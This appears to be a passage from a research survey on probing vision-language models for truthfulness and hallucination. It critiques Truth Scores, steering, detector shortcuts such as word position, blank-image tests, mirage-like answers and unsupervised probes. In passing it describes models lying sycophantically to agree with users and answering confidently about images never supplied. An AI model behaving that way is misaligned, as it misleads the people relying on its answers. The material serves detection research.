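- **Same components:** the attention heads or layers that separate true from false in text also do so with images.
- **Same direction:** within those components, true and false examples separate along the same direction.
- **Same probe:** a text-trained probe classifies answers about images correctly without any adjustment, including its cut-off.

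A simple example shows how far apart these claims can be. Suppose a head's output consists of two numbers, and that in text it is (1, 0) for true answers and (−1, 0) for false ones. A text-trained probe will call an answer true if the first number is positive. The table shows how it would do on four possible sets of image examples, with equal numbers of true and false answers:

| True answers about images | False answers about images | Accuracy of a new probe trained on images | AUROC of the text probe | Accuracy of the text probe |
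|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| (4, 0) | (2, 0) | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 100% | 0.5 | 50% |
| (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 100% | 0 | 0% |

The head is equally informative in every row, but the text probe works unchanged only in the top row. A few labelled images would be enough to correct the cut-off for (4, 0) and (2, 0), where the direction is right, but no cut-off helps for (0, 1) and (0, −1).

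### Choi and colleagues' Truth Scores

Choi and colleagues tested whether the same attention heads distinguish right from hallucinated answers in text models and VLMs. They trained their probes on the heads of both, using a passage as context for the text models and an image for the VLMs. A head's Truth Score is its probe's accuracy on held-out examples, averaged over five splits. They then correlated the Truth Scores of a VLM's heads with those of the same heads in its text model.

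| Data for the text model | Data for the VLM | Correlation within a family |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | HaluEval, text only | 0.77 to 0.98 over the top three rows |
| HaluEval | HaluEval with a black image | |
| PhD with text | PhD with images | |
| HaluEval | RLHF-V with images | 0.51 to 0.64 over the bottom two rows (Vicuna family) |
| PhD with text, plus HaluEval | PhD and RLHF-V with images | |

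HaluEval is a text benchmark whose questions come with a passage of background knowledge. The correlations of 0.77 to 0.98 cover both the Vicuna and Qwen2.5 families, but the VLM receives real images only in the PhD comparison. The highest correlations may therefore show only that a VLM still processes text much like the language model it was built from.

The bottom two rows are a harder test because the model, the dataset and the type of context all change. A correlation of 0.51 to 0.64 means the text model's scores account for 26% to 41% of the variation in the VLM's scores. Some of the remaining variation could come from the change of dataset rather than the images.

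Vicuna's scores had a correlation of only 0.04 to 0.08 with those of Mistral-7B, but Mistral may still have similar heads. Heads within a layer have no natural order, so the fifth head in one model needn't correspond to the fifth head in another. Two unrelated models could therefore have equally many truth-related heads and still show no correlation.

Choi and colleagues rotated one model's probe weights to match the other's, similar to how Duan and colleagues aligned subspaces between VLMs. When they ran the rotated probes on the other model, the correlation with that model's own Truth Scores rose from 0.10 to 0.31. But they had fitted the rotation to that model's probes, so some improvement was likely anyway.

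It's also uncertain whether the scores belong to individual heads. According to an appendix, the researchers took the attention output after its final matrix multiplication and cut it into one piece per head. But that multiplication mixes the heads, so each piece would contain contributions from every head in the layer. If the description is accurate, the correlations show that VLMs keep truth-related information in the same blocks of coordinates, but not necessarily in the same heads.

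Choi and colleagues argue that the scores persist after training with images because the weights changed mostly in early layers, while 16 of LLaVA-1.5's 20 highest-scoring heads (80%) are in layers 10 to 31. But that range covers 22 of the model's 32 layers, or 69%. If the 20 heads were scattered at random, about 14 would fall in that range on average, and 16 or more would fall there about one time in five. The location of the top heads therefore adds little to the explanation.

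### Equal scores with opposite directions

A Truth Score measures how well a head separates true from false answers, but not the direction in which it separates them. This matters for the PhD benchmark, where the text contradicts the photograph, so the right answer changes from one version to the other.

Suppose "no" is the right answer to 70% of the questions when the model gets the image. "Yes" is then right for 70% when it gets the text. A head that encodes only the answer word would have a Truth Score of 70% in both versions, which would look like perfect inheritance, but its two probes would point in opposite directions. The probe trained on text would be only 30% accurate on images. In all four PhD examples in the paper, "yes" is right with the text and "no" is right with the image. Four examples are too few to establish the proportion in the whole dataset, but they make this explanation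 worth ruling out.

### Amplifying the high-scoring heads

Choi and colleagues also used the scores to change what the models write. Their method, TruthProbe, multiplies each head's output by

*g* = 1 + λ · norm(*S*)

where *S* is the head's Truth Score, "norm" rescales the scores within each layer, and λ sets the strength. For captions, the rescaling subtracts the layer's average score. With λ = 7.5, a head 10 percentage points above average gets a multiplier of 1.75, and one 10 points below average gets 0.25. For POPE, the scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and λ is between 0.1 and 0.3, so every head stays the same or becomes slightly stronger.

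The next table compares the original models with versions that use Truth Scores from the text model or from the VLM itself. POPE accuracy is averaged over the benchmark's three versions. The CHAIR figures are the percentage of hallucinated objects among all objects mentioned in captions of 500 images.

| | POPE: original | Text model's scores | VLM's own scores | CHAIR: original | Text model's scores | VLM's own scores |
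|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 86.9 | 86.7 | 86.8 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 87.7 | 88.3 | 88.2 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 87.6 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 85.1 | 87.3 | 87.1 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

Scores from the text model worked about as well as the VLM's own on POPE, and better on LLaVA's captions. But the gains on POPE are small, and LLaVA-1.5 had none. It simply said "yes" more often, both for objects that were present (up from 79.1% to 80.1%) and, the accuracy figures imply, for objects that were absent (up from 5.3% to 6.7%). In LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL, wrong "yes" answers also increased, but correct ones increased more. Lowering the cut-off for "yes" could have the same effect in a model that says "no" too readily.

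The captions improved more, at least for the two LLaVA models. But CHAIR doesn't penalise a caption for leaving objects out, so vaguer captions would also score better. For Qwen2.5-VL, one table shows the share of captions with a hallucination falling from 13.2% to 12.2%, while another shows it rising from 13.0% to 13.2% in what appears to be the same test.

As a control, the researchers replaced the rescaled scores with random multipliers, and LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE fell to 86.1%. But the random multipliers ranged from 0 to 2, while the real ones for this model ranged only from 1 to 1.2, so the random ones could have lowered accuracy more just because they changed the model more. Shuffling the real Truth Scores among the heads would be a fairer control.

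Even a large improvement would not show whether the truth direction found in text also applies to images, because TruthProbe never uses the probes' weights. It makes a head's whole output stronger or weaker, regardless of which direction in that output represents truth.

### Directions from text that affect answers about images

Evidence that text and images share directions comes from concepts other than truth. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2024) studied tasks such as naming a country's capital. The researchers gave a text model five examples ("Greece : Athens") and saved the hidden state at the token just before the next answer. This state, called a task vector, summarises the task. They then inserted it into a VLM that had received only a picture of something to apply the task to, with no instructions.

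LLaVA-1.5 averaged 37% accuracy over six tasks when given task vectors from Vicuna, the text-only model it was built from, and 32% with vectors it had formed itself from the same text examples. Guessing a typical answer gave 14%. A state from a text-only model can therefore control what a VLM built from it does with an image. The two models' task vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.95, against a baseline of 0.58 for mismatched vectors. Because both models had received the same text, this similarity shows only that training with images changed the vectors little.

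In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2026) worked with directions instead of whole hidden states. One of their methods, mean shift, computes a difference of means by averaging the hidden states of words that express a concept, such as counting, and subtracting the average for other words in the same sentences. Adding this vector to a VLM's hidden states raised accuracy on CV-Bench, a test of visual reasoning, by up to 7.3 percentage points for spatial relations and 3.3 points for counting. On counting questions from CLEVR, the gain reached 34.2 points.

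These vectors came from text-only models, so the VLMs must have partly kept the original directions. But a vector that makes a model better at counting may only strengthen its tendency to count. It doesn't necessarily separate right counts from wrong ones, which a truth probe needs to do.

Shared ancestry between models seems to matter for transferring directions as well as heads. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) moved directions the other way, from VLMs to text models. A direction from Qwen2.5-VL worked in text-only Qwen2.5-7B, but three other transfers failed.

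Similarity between image and text states is much weaker evidence than these interventions. It usually rises from layer to layer, which researchers often take as a sign that the model is integrating the image. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that the similarity can stay high even when the image tokens are corrupted. States can become similar by passing through the same layers, even if they don't carry the same content.

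### The same passage as text and as an image

A photograph and a sentence differ in content as well as in form. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, removed the difference in content by giving 13 models the same passage either as text or as a picture of that text. Each passage contradicted an answer that the model had given consistently from memory. The researchers measured how often the model followed the passage, counting a question only if all three sampled answers did so. If *I* and *T* are the rates for images and text, the gap is

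*G* = 100 × (*I* − *T*) / (*I* + *T*)

NQ-Swap is a dataset that replaces the correct answer in a passage with another name. On this dataset, LLaVA-1.6-7B followed the pictures only about half as often as the text (a gap of −34), while Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the pictures about 8% more often (a gap of +4).

Much of LLaVA's gap could arise because details in its images are hard to read. When Lee and colleagues prepared Qwen2.5-VL's images as LLaVA's are prepared, in views of 336 by 336 pixels, Qwen2.5-VL's gap changed from +10 to −37 on the questions in that test. A text-trained probe might therefore fail on images because the information never reached the language model, even if the truth direction was the same for text and images. A transfer test should first check that the model can read or recognise what the image shows.

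When the models received a text and a picture that contradicted each other, the order often decided which one their answer followed. On another dataset, ConflictQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B strongly favoured whichever came second, scoring −69 when that was the text and +74 when it was the picture. Lee and colleagues measured answers rather than hidden states, so their results don't show whether the truth direction changed. They do show that equivalent content can lead to different answers, and a probe trained to predict whether a model's answer is right would then be used on answers with different error rates for text and for images.

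### General and specific truth directions

Even within text, a truth probe often fails on a new kind of data. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), a study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, found that probes trained on one text task often failed on others, and that the directions learned for different tasks were nearly perpendicular. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on HaluEval, the dataset behind many of Choi and colleagues' Truth Scores. Their AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.47, although new probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. When a text probe fails on images, the cause may therefore be the change in questions rather than the images.

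Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that such failures don't rule out a general truth direction. In their view, a model has some directions that work for nearly all kinds of truth, some that work for a few and some that work for only one. A probe trained on one kind of data may find a mixture of these.

Their main tests used text statements and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, including facts, logic and fiction, generally worked on the others. They failed on two kinds of lying:

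- In **sycophantic lying**, the model changes its answer to agree with the user.
- In **expectation-inverted lying**, the user asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement breaks the user's expectation.

The probes' AUROC on these was about 0.55. But a single linear probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so a common solution existed even though training separate probes hadn't produced it.

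Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost perfectly from a modified cosine similarity between two probes' weights, **a** and **b**:

**a**ᵀ**Σb** / √(**a**ᵀ**Σa** · **b**ᵀ**Σb**)

Here **Σ** is the covariance of the test data, so the formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. This correlation explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The two measures differ because hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. For example, probes with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but if the two coordinates have a correlation of −0.8, so do the probes' scores. This could explain how the TruthfulQA probes scored below chance on HaluEval even though the absolute cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.08. Comparing text and image probes by angle alone could be misleading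 for the same reason.

Further training can also change how truth directions relate to each other. Probes trained on four kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama-70B, but 0.62 in the chat version. Training with images might make truth directions diverge in a similar way, but these experiments included no images.

### What a direct test would need

A course project at the University of Wisconsin, *Multimodal Geometry of Truth*, set out to extend Marks and Tegmark's work to images, using 1,000 captioned images and swapping captions to create false statements. The students didn't complete the image experiments because their software didn't support multimodal data. Their conclusion mentions inconsistent separation in multimodal tasks, but no results support it.

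A better test would pair each image with a written description of the same scene and ask the same questions about both. Researchers could train a probe on the text version and test it on images of new scenes, using only questions that the VLM answers correctly in both forms. Half of the supplied "yes" answers should be true and half false, and the same goes for "no". Running the text probe on other text datasets would show how much performance it loses when the data changes but the input is still text.

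The result is easiest to judge against a probe trained on images. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses this approach for steering, measuring how much of the original vector's effect a transferred vector recovers. For probes, the equivalent would be

recovery = (AUROC of text probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of image probe − 0.5)

If the text probe scores 0.70 on images and the image probe scores 0.90, the recovery is 0.20/0.40, or 50%.

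If recovery is low, training one probe on text and images together might still work, as it did for Ying and colleagues' datasets. But its success wouldn't prove that text and images share a direction. Suppose true and false answers are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) for text, and at (0, 1) and (0, −1) for images. A probe with weights (1, 1) classifies all of them correctly by adding two unrelated directions.

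Erasing the text direction from the hidden states would distinguish these cases. In the example, removing the first coordinate destroys the separation in text but not in images. If an image probe trained after the erasure were less accurate than one trained before it, text and images would share at least part of their signal. Ying and colleagues used this kind of erasure to find directions that several kinds of text share.

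A shared direction might still have little influence on the model's answers. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama-8B on factual questions, most directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased its preference for the correct answer, but the general direction reduced it. A probe that works on both text and images could therefore be useful for detecting errors but not for correcting them.

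## Is the probe reading the image or a shortcut?

A detector can find hallucinations in captions without using the image. Hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption, so a program that only counts words does much better than chance. The type of question, the answer word and the object's name offer similar shortcuts. To find out which shortcut a detector relies on, researchers have to change one and keep the others fixed.

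### A word's position as a detector

Chen and colleagues, who also listed CHAIR's labelling errors, compared seven published detectors with a baseline that only counts words. They collected descriptions of 5,000 MSCOCO photographs from each of six VLMs: LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B, InstructBLIP-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. CHAIR labelled the objects in the descriptions, and each detector scored an object at the first token of its first mention. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six models.

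| Detector | What it treats as a sign of hallucination | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log likelihood | The word had a low probability | 0.703 |
| Entropy | The model spread its probability over many words | 0.719 |
| Internal Confidence | The logit lens doesn't find the word at any image token | 0.762 |
| Contextual Lens | The word's hidden state resembles no image token's | 0.732 |
| GLSIM | The word's hidden state resembles neither the relevant image tokens' nor the last prompt token's | 0.795 |
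| SVAR | The word pays little attention to the image | 0.813 |
| PAS | The word pays much attention to the caption so far | 0.812 |
| Position | The word comes late in the caption | 0.797 |
| Position divided by caption length | The word comes late for a caption of this length | 0.805 |

Position alone came within 0.016 of the best detector. In both LLaVA models, position divided by length beat all seven detectors, but it can only be calculated once the caption is finished, so it can't provide a warning while the model is writing. The best detectors had a clearer lead over position in newer models, about 0.05 in Qwen3-VL and 0.08 in Gemma-4. On Objects365, position averaged 0.660, compared with 0.714 for GLSIM, the best detector there.

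*Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* reports the same tendency in 16,000 human-labelled InstructBLIP captions. Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. Models may mention large, obvious objects first and leave small ones, which are harder to recognise, for later. They may also guess at new objects from those already in the caption, for example by adding a knife that isn't in the image after mentioning a plate and a fork.

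### Do the detectors depend on position?

In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the scores of four detectors (Contextual Lens, GLSIM, SVAR and PAS) had rank correlations of at least 0.70 with position. A correlation could arise even if a detector used the image, because hallucinations really are more common later on. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the captions in two ways and scored the same objects again:

- **Removal:** They deleted all the complete sentences before the object, which moved it towards the start.
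- **Replacement:** They swapped those sentences for filler of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." This took away most of the information but left the object roughly where it was.

The test used only objects from the fifth sentence onwards, so that there was enough earlier text to remove. If a detector depends only on position, removing that text should lower its score, and replacing the text should hardly change the score. If removal lowers a score by 1 and replacement lowers it by 0.07, position explains 93% of the drop. Position explained 93% of the drop for SVAR, 98% for PAS, 67% for GLSIM and 20% for Contextual Lens.

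Caption length can explain much of this for SVAR and PAS, because each head divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens so far. Suppose a head divides it evenly over 576 image tokens, 24 other prompt tokens and the caption. After 20 caption tokens, the caption gets 20/620, or 3%, and the image gets 93%. After 100 caption tokens, the caption gets 14% and the image 82%. Both detectors would therefore rate later words as riskier, regardless of what they are.

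Internal Confidence didn't change because it uses only the image tokens, which come before the caption and so aren't affected by it. The two detectors based on word probabilities changed in the opposite direction or not at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that an object's name is less predictable without its context, so these detectors rate it as more suspicious.

Position had a smaller direct effect in Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4, though SVAR and PAS still tended to depend on it.

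### The blank-image test

The blank-image test replaces the photograph with a uniform image and keeps the text and the original labels. A detector that depends on the photograph should then fall to chance, so one that keeps its score must be using something other than the photograph.

Chen and colleagues used plain grey. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the share of warnings that are correct, averaged over cut-offs from strict to loose. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the hallucination rate, which was 0.228 for LLaVA-1.5-13B. The table combines the results of this test with the position results for that model.

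| Detector | Share of the drop explained by position | Performance with a grey image |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log likelihood, Entropy | no drop | at or below chance |
| Internal Confidence | no drop | at or below chance |
| Contextual Lens | 20% | just above chance |
| GLSIM | 67% | just above chance |
| SVAR | 93% | almost unchanged |
| PAS | 98% | almost unchanged |

SVAR measures attention to the image, yet it worked almost as well when the image was blank. PAS has another limitation in LLaVA because it uses only the first layer, and the vector that enters this layer for each word does not yet contain any information about the image.

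The result depends on the model as well as the detector. SVAR performed worse with a grey image in Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, as did PAS in InternVL2. Detectors are not always more sensitive to the image in newer models, since SVAR was less sensitive in Qwen3.5-9B than in Qwen3-VL.

The colour of the blank image seems to matter little. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested four kinds on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model answered a question about an image instead of declining 72.6% of the time with black, 73.2% with white, 73.6% with random noise and 74.6% with grey. These rates are well within each other's margins of error.

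Failing the blank-image test is stronger evidence than passing it. A detector that still works on a grey image clearly doesn't need the photograph, but one that falls to chance may depend on the photograph in a way unrelated to the claim. The same paper makes this distinction for answers, separating whether they change with the image from whether the model declines to answer when the image is wrong. When given a wrong image of a similar kind, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a different answer in 87% of 500 cases but switched from answering to declining in only 1%.

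### Which hallucinations do they catch?

Chen and colleagues also used the grey image to divide the hallucinations into two groups. They gave the model its own caption with the grey image and checked whether it would still write the hallucinated object at the same point. They called the hallucination language-based if it did and image-sensitive if it didn't.

In LLaVA-1.5-13B, all five detectors that use internal signals beat the two that use word probabilities on language-based hallucinations, by 0.12 to 0.24 in AUPRC. They had no consistent advantage on image-sensitive hallucinations, where the probability detectors beat some of them by up to 0.11.

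This contrast probably comes partly from how the groups were formed. A word that the model would write even without the photograph is likely to have a high probability, which the probability detectors treat as a sign that the object is real. This puts them at a disadvantage on language-based hallucinations. The grey image could also change some predictions just because it is unlike anything in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues point out that this would move language-based cases into the image-sensitive group, not the reverse.

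### When small objects come first

If an object's position in the caption works as a signal because models leave the difficult objects until last, it should stop working when the order changes. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking the models to describe the smallest and least obvious objects before the prominent ones. They compared the detectors mainly on objects that appeared in both the new and original captions.

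In LLaVA-1.5-13B, hallucinations moved much closer to the start of the response, and SVAR and PAS fell to near chance. The three detectors based on the image tokens or on similarity to them now did better than both. The effect was smaller in Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4. With an ordinary rewording that asked for the most obvious objects first, position still predicted hallucination as well as before.

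A blind user might ask for small objects first, to learn about details that a standard description leaves until the end. SVAR would then be a poor choice, even though it had the best average score on the standard test.

### Combining detectors

Detectors that rely on different signals should work better together. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the detectors' scores from 5,000 further images, starting with position and adding one group at a time. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the AUPRC rose as follows:

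| Inputs | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Position | 0.51 |
| + SVAR and PAS | 0.53 |
| + Contextual Lens and GLSIM | 0.61 |
| + Internal Confidence | 0.66 |
| + Negative log likelihood and Entropy | 0.71 |

SVAR and PAS had the highest average AUROCs over the six models, but they added almost nothing to position in this model. The word-probability detectors, which were the worst, still raised the AUROC by 0.05 when added to all the others. The full combination had an AUROC of 0.89, about 0.06 above position alone. In Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4, SVAR and PAS did add substantially to position.

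### What carries over to trained probes?

All seven detectors are fixed formulas with at most a few settings. Chen and colleagues excluded detectors that train a classifier, so they tested no trained probes, and anything their results suggest about probes is an inference.

Probes may have the same weakness. A language model needs to keep track of word order, so its hidden states probably contain information about position. SVAR and PAS pick up position by accident, whereas training on captions pushes a probe to use anything that predicts the labels. But a probe can also learn to combine position with better signals, as the logistic regression did, so it could depend on position either more or less than a fixed formula does.

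For LLaVA-1.5-7B on MSCOCO captions, a word's position alone gave an AUROC of 0.834. TruthLens and the probe in CLOSE scored 0.91 and 0.90 for the same model, but on different images and with different ways of counting objects, so the gaps of 0.07 to 0.08 are only a rough guide to what these detectors add. *HaloProbe* (2026) has a more transparent design. Its trained detector receives the word's position and number of repetitions as separate inputs, alongside attention to the image and the model's scores, so researchers can remove the internal signals and measure how much performance drops.

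The position shortcut doesn't apply to a probe on the question-end state in POPE, because every prediction comes from the same point in the prompt. The main risks are that the probe relies on the answer word or the question itself instead of the image.

### Answers that don't need the image

The answers to some questions are easy to guess. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes VLMs that answer questions about images they were never given. The models often describe an image that would justify the answer, and these descriptions are not noticeably different from those of real images. Just mentioning the benchmark's name made the models significantly more accurate, which suggests they had learned the benchmarks' patterns in training.

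Ben-Levi and colleagues looked for signs of this behaviour in the hidden states when the image is present. They ran each question with and without its image and labelled the answer from the run with the image:

- It was **mirage-like** if both runs gave the same answer in similar words, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts.
- It was **non-mirage-like** if the model, without the image, said that it was uncertain or couldn't answer.
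- It was **ambiguous** if the model answered confidently without the image but gave a different answer or explanation with it. The researchers left these cases out.

These labels don't record whether an answer is true, and they only approximate whether it depends on the image. For example, a model may use an X-ray and still give the answer it would have guessed without it, and that answer would be labeled mirage-like.

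To reduce differences in wording, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question in four ways without changing its meaning. If the original and its rephrasings produced at least one mirage-like and one non-mirage-like answer, the researchers used one of each as a contrast pair, so both members of a pair had the same image and nearly the same question.

The questions came from VQA-RAD (radiology), MedXpertQA (medicine more widely) and MMMU-Pro (many college subjects). The main results are for Ovis2.5-2B and a 32B version of Qwen3-VL. A third model and a fourth benchmark, on microscopy, produced too few non-mirage-like answers to use.

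Ben-Levi and colleagues trained probes on the full hidden states, the feed-forward outputs, the attention outputs and the outputs of individual heads. The table gives the accuracy of the hidden-state probes after training on contrast pairs from all three benchmarks. Guessing would score 50%. The text baseline is a naive Bayes classifier that uses only the words and two-word phrases in the answer.

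| | Ovis2.5-2B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Text baseline | 64.9% | 52.2% |
| Logistic regression | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Two-layer network | 72.8% | 60.4% |
| Logistic regression on all layers joined | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| Difference probe | 91.8% | 77.4% |

Logistic regression did about as well as the network, which is consistent with a linear signal. The results were similar at the other reading sites. For example, probes on the feed-forward outputs scored 72.0% and 59.7%.

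The lead over the text baseline is only 7 and 9 percentage points. The contrastive data contained just 164 examples for Ovis and 738 for Qwen, and each test set had at most 100. An accuracy of 72% on 100 examples has a standard error of 4.5 points, although averaging over several test sets reduces this somewhat. For the attention sites, the researchers reported the best test accuracy among all heads and layers, which inflates the result for the same reasons as layer selection. Naive Bayes is also a weak text classifier, so a probe could beat it and still rely on clues in the wording.

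The pairing was necessary. When the researchers trained on all the labelled examples instead, the text baseline rose to 75.7% for Ovis and 72.8% for Qwen. Logistic regression on the hidden states reached only 71.4% and 59.0%.

### Why the difference probe has an easier task

The difference probe's 92% and 77% aren't comparable with the other scores. An ordinary probe receives the hidden state from one run, **h**<sub>image</sub>. The difference probe receives

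Δ**h** = **h**<sub>image</sub> − **h**<sub>no image</sub>

for the same question. It is therefore given a matched pair of runs and only has to detect how far, and in which direction, the image moved the hidden state. The ordinary probe has to judge a single answer without knowing what the model would have done otherwise.

The difference probe also uses information from both runs that define the label. An answer is non-mirage-like because the model expressed uncertainty in the run without the image, and the hidden states from that run may well contain this uncertainty. If the researchers averaged those states over the model's own words, such as "I can't see an image", the label would be almost explicit in the probe's input. The paper doesn't specify whether the averaged words were the model's.

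Anyone who has made both runs can reproduce the labels perfectly without a probe by comparing the two answers, since that is how the researchers assigned them. The high score suggests that the image changes the hidden states less, or differently, when an answer is mirage-like. It doesn't show that someone could detect such an answer from a normal run with 92% accuracy.

### Text bias or an invented image?

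Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirage-like answers have two causes. In **textual bias**, the model infers the answer from the question without using visual information. With a **spurious image**, it forms an internal representation of visual content that isn't there and answers as if that content were present. Cleaning up the questions in a benchmark could reduce textual bias but probably not spurious images.

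The main evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the question rarely reveals the answer. GPT-5-mini judged that a person would need the image for 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like answers, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. The researchers suggest that VQA-RAD contains mostly spurious images, while the other two mix spurious images with questions that reveal the answer. They suggest these two causes would lie along different directions, making them harder for a single probe to detect.

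They also measured how much the question itself helps the model:

PHI = log *p*(right answer | question) − log *p*(right answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, this Prior Harnessing Index averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. With natural logarithms, these averages mean that the question typically made the right answer 3.3 times as probable on MMMU-Pro and about a third less probable on VQA-RAD.

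One of their own tests counts against the explanation. If mixing two causes lowers a probe's accuracy, training it on one kind of question should raise it. They trained separate probes on the MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA questions that need the image and on those that don't, but accuracy stayed between 58% and 61%. They reply that the questions a person can answer without the image differ from those a model can, which is why they introduced PHI. Training separate probes on high-PHI and low-PHI questions would have been a more direct test, but they didn't report one. VQA-RAD differs from the other two datasets in subject and question format, and either difference could make its answers easier to separate. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two causes as a hypothesis that still needs to be tested by intervening on the hidden states.

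### Probes without labels can find the wrong feature

Contrast pairs remove some shortcuts, but they don't determine which of the remaining differences a probe learns. This is especially a problem for contrast-consistent search, which has no labels. Burns and colleagues argued that truth has a consistency that few other features share, because a statement and its negation can't both be true. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this consistency isn't enough to identify truth.

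Their proof is short. Take any yes/no property of a question, such as whether its photograph was taken outdoors, and let *o* be 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. Now define a probe that outputs *o* after the answer "Yes" and 1 − *o* after "No". Its loss is

consistency = [*o* − (1 − (1 − *o*))]² = 0

confidence = [min(*o*, 1 − *o*)]² = 0

This is the lowest possible loss. When the probe averages its two outputs to answer a question about a dog, it gets ½ [*o* + 1 − (1 − *o*)] = *o*, so it would answer "yes" for every outdoor photograph and "no" for every indoor one.

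The proof shows that such a probe exists, not that training will produce it. A linear probe can behave this way only if being outdoors raises its score after "Yes" and lowers it after "No", and hidden states may not be arranged that way. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which probes training produces in practice. They used text models, mainly Chinchilla-70B, and trained each probe from 50 random starting points.

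- **Random words:** They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The unsupervised probes did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the contrast-consistent probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.
- **A stated opinion:** They inserted a sentence saying that a character called Alice thought the review was positive, or negative, at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's.
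- **An implied opinion:** Alice sorted texts by topic and, in the worked examples, always gave the wrong answer about companies. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the right one.

Logistic regression trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the hidden states contained the right information. The unsupervised methods had picked up whatever was most prominent. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) similarly states that these methods assume the wanted feature is the most salient difference within the contrast pairs.

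The result doesn't prove that the probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe could get the same score by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one in the supplied answer.

As a partial remedy, Laurito and colleagues proposed grouping the contrast pairs into clusters and centring the hidden states within each cluster. A feature that separates the clusters, such as "Banana" or "Shed", then no longer dominates. This helps when the distracting feature forms clear groups, but it could also remove information about truth if the clusters separate true from false.

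The same problem could affect VLMs, although these experiments included no images. A misleading caption under a photograph resembles Alice's stated opinion, so an unsupervised probe's output might match the caption instead of the photograph. This won't always happen, since misleading examples didn't lower the accuracy of Burns and colleagues' probe. Testing a probe on a few labelled examples in which the caption and the photograph disagree would show which one its output matches.

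### Floors and ceilings

Labels solve the problem of prominence but not of shortcuts, because a probe with labels can use any feature that correlates with them. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe's score with two reference points. The floor is the score that simple inputs, chosen in advance, can already achieve. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could get from the full input. The distance between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

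*U* = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg recalculated several well-known results this way, including Marks and Tegmark's truth probes. A classifier that used only short strings of letters and words was near chance on most of their datasets. But it was 97% to 99% accurate on the two sets of number comparisons, so a probe's high accuracy when trained and tested on those sets is little evidence that it detects anything beyond the wording. The transfer from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary is better evidence, because the text classifier's accuracy fell to 49% there while the probes reached 97%.

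When the true ceiling is unknown, Garg sets it to 1, which can only lower *U*. The same formula gives the following values for the results above. Using it with AUROC is an adaptation, since Garg used accuracy for categories and explained variance for quantities.

| Result | Floor | Score | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAR, average of six models (AUROC) | 0.797, position | 0.813 | 8% |
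| All seven detectors plus position, LLaVA-1.5-13B (AUROC) | 0.83, position | 0.89 | 35% |
| Mirage probe, Ovis (accuracy) | 0.649, answer text | 0.722 | 21% |
| Mirage probe, Qwen (accuracy) | 0.522, answer text | 0.612 | 19% |
| Number comparisons to Spanish (accuracy) | 0.49, statement text | 0.97 | 94% |

A detector that scores below the floor can still be useful. Internal Confidence had a lower average AUROC than position, but it fell to chance with a grey image and improved the combination that already included position, so its information came from something other than position. It's therefore worth training one classifier on the simple inputs alone and another on the simple inputs plus the probe's score, and reporting how much the second improves on the first. Garg also discusses this approach, under the name conditional probing.

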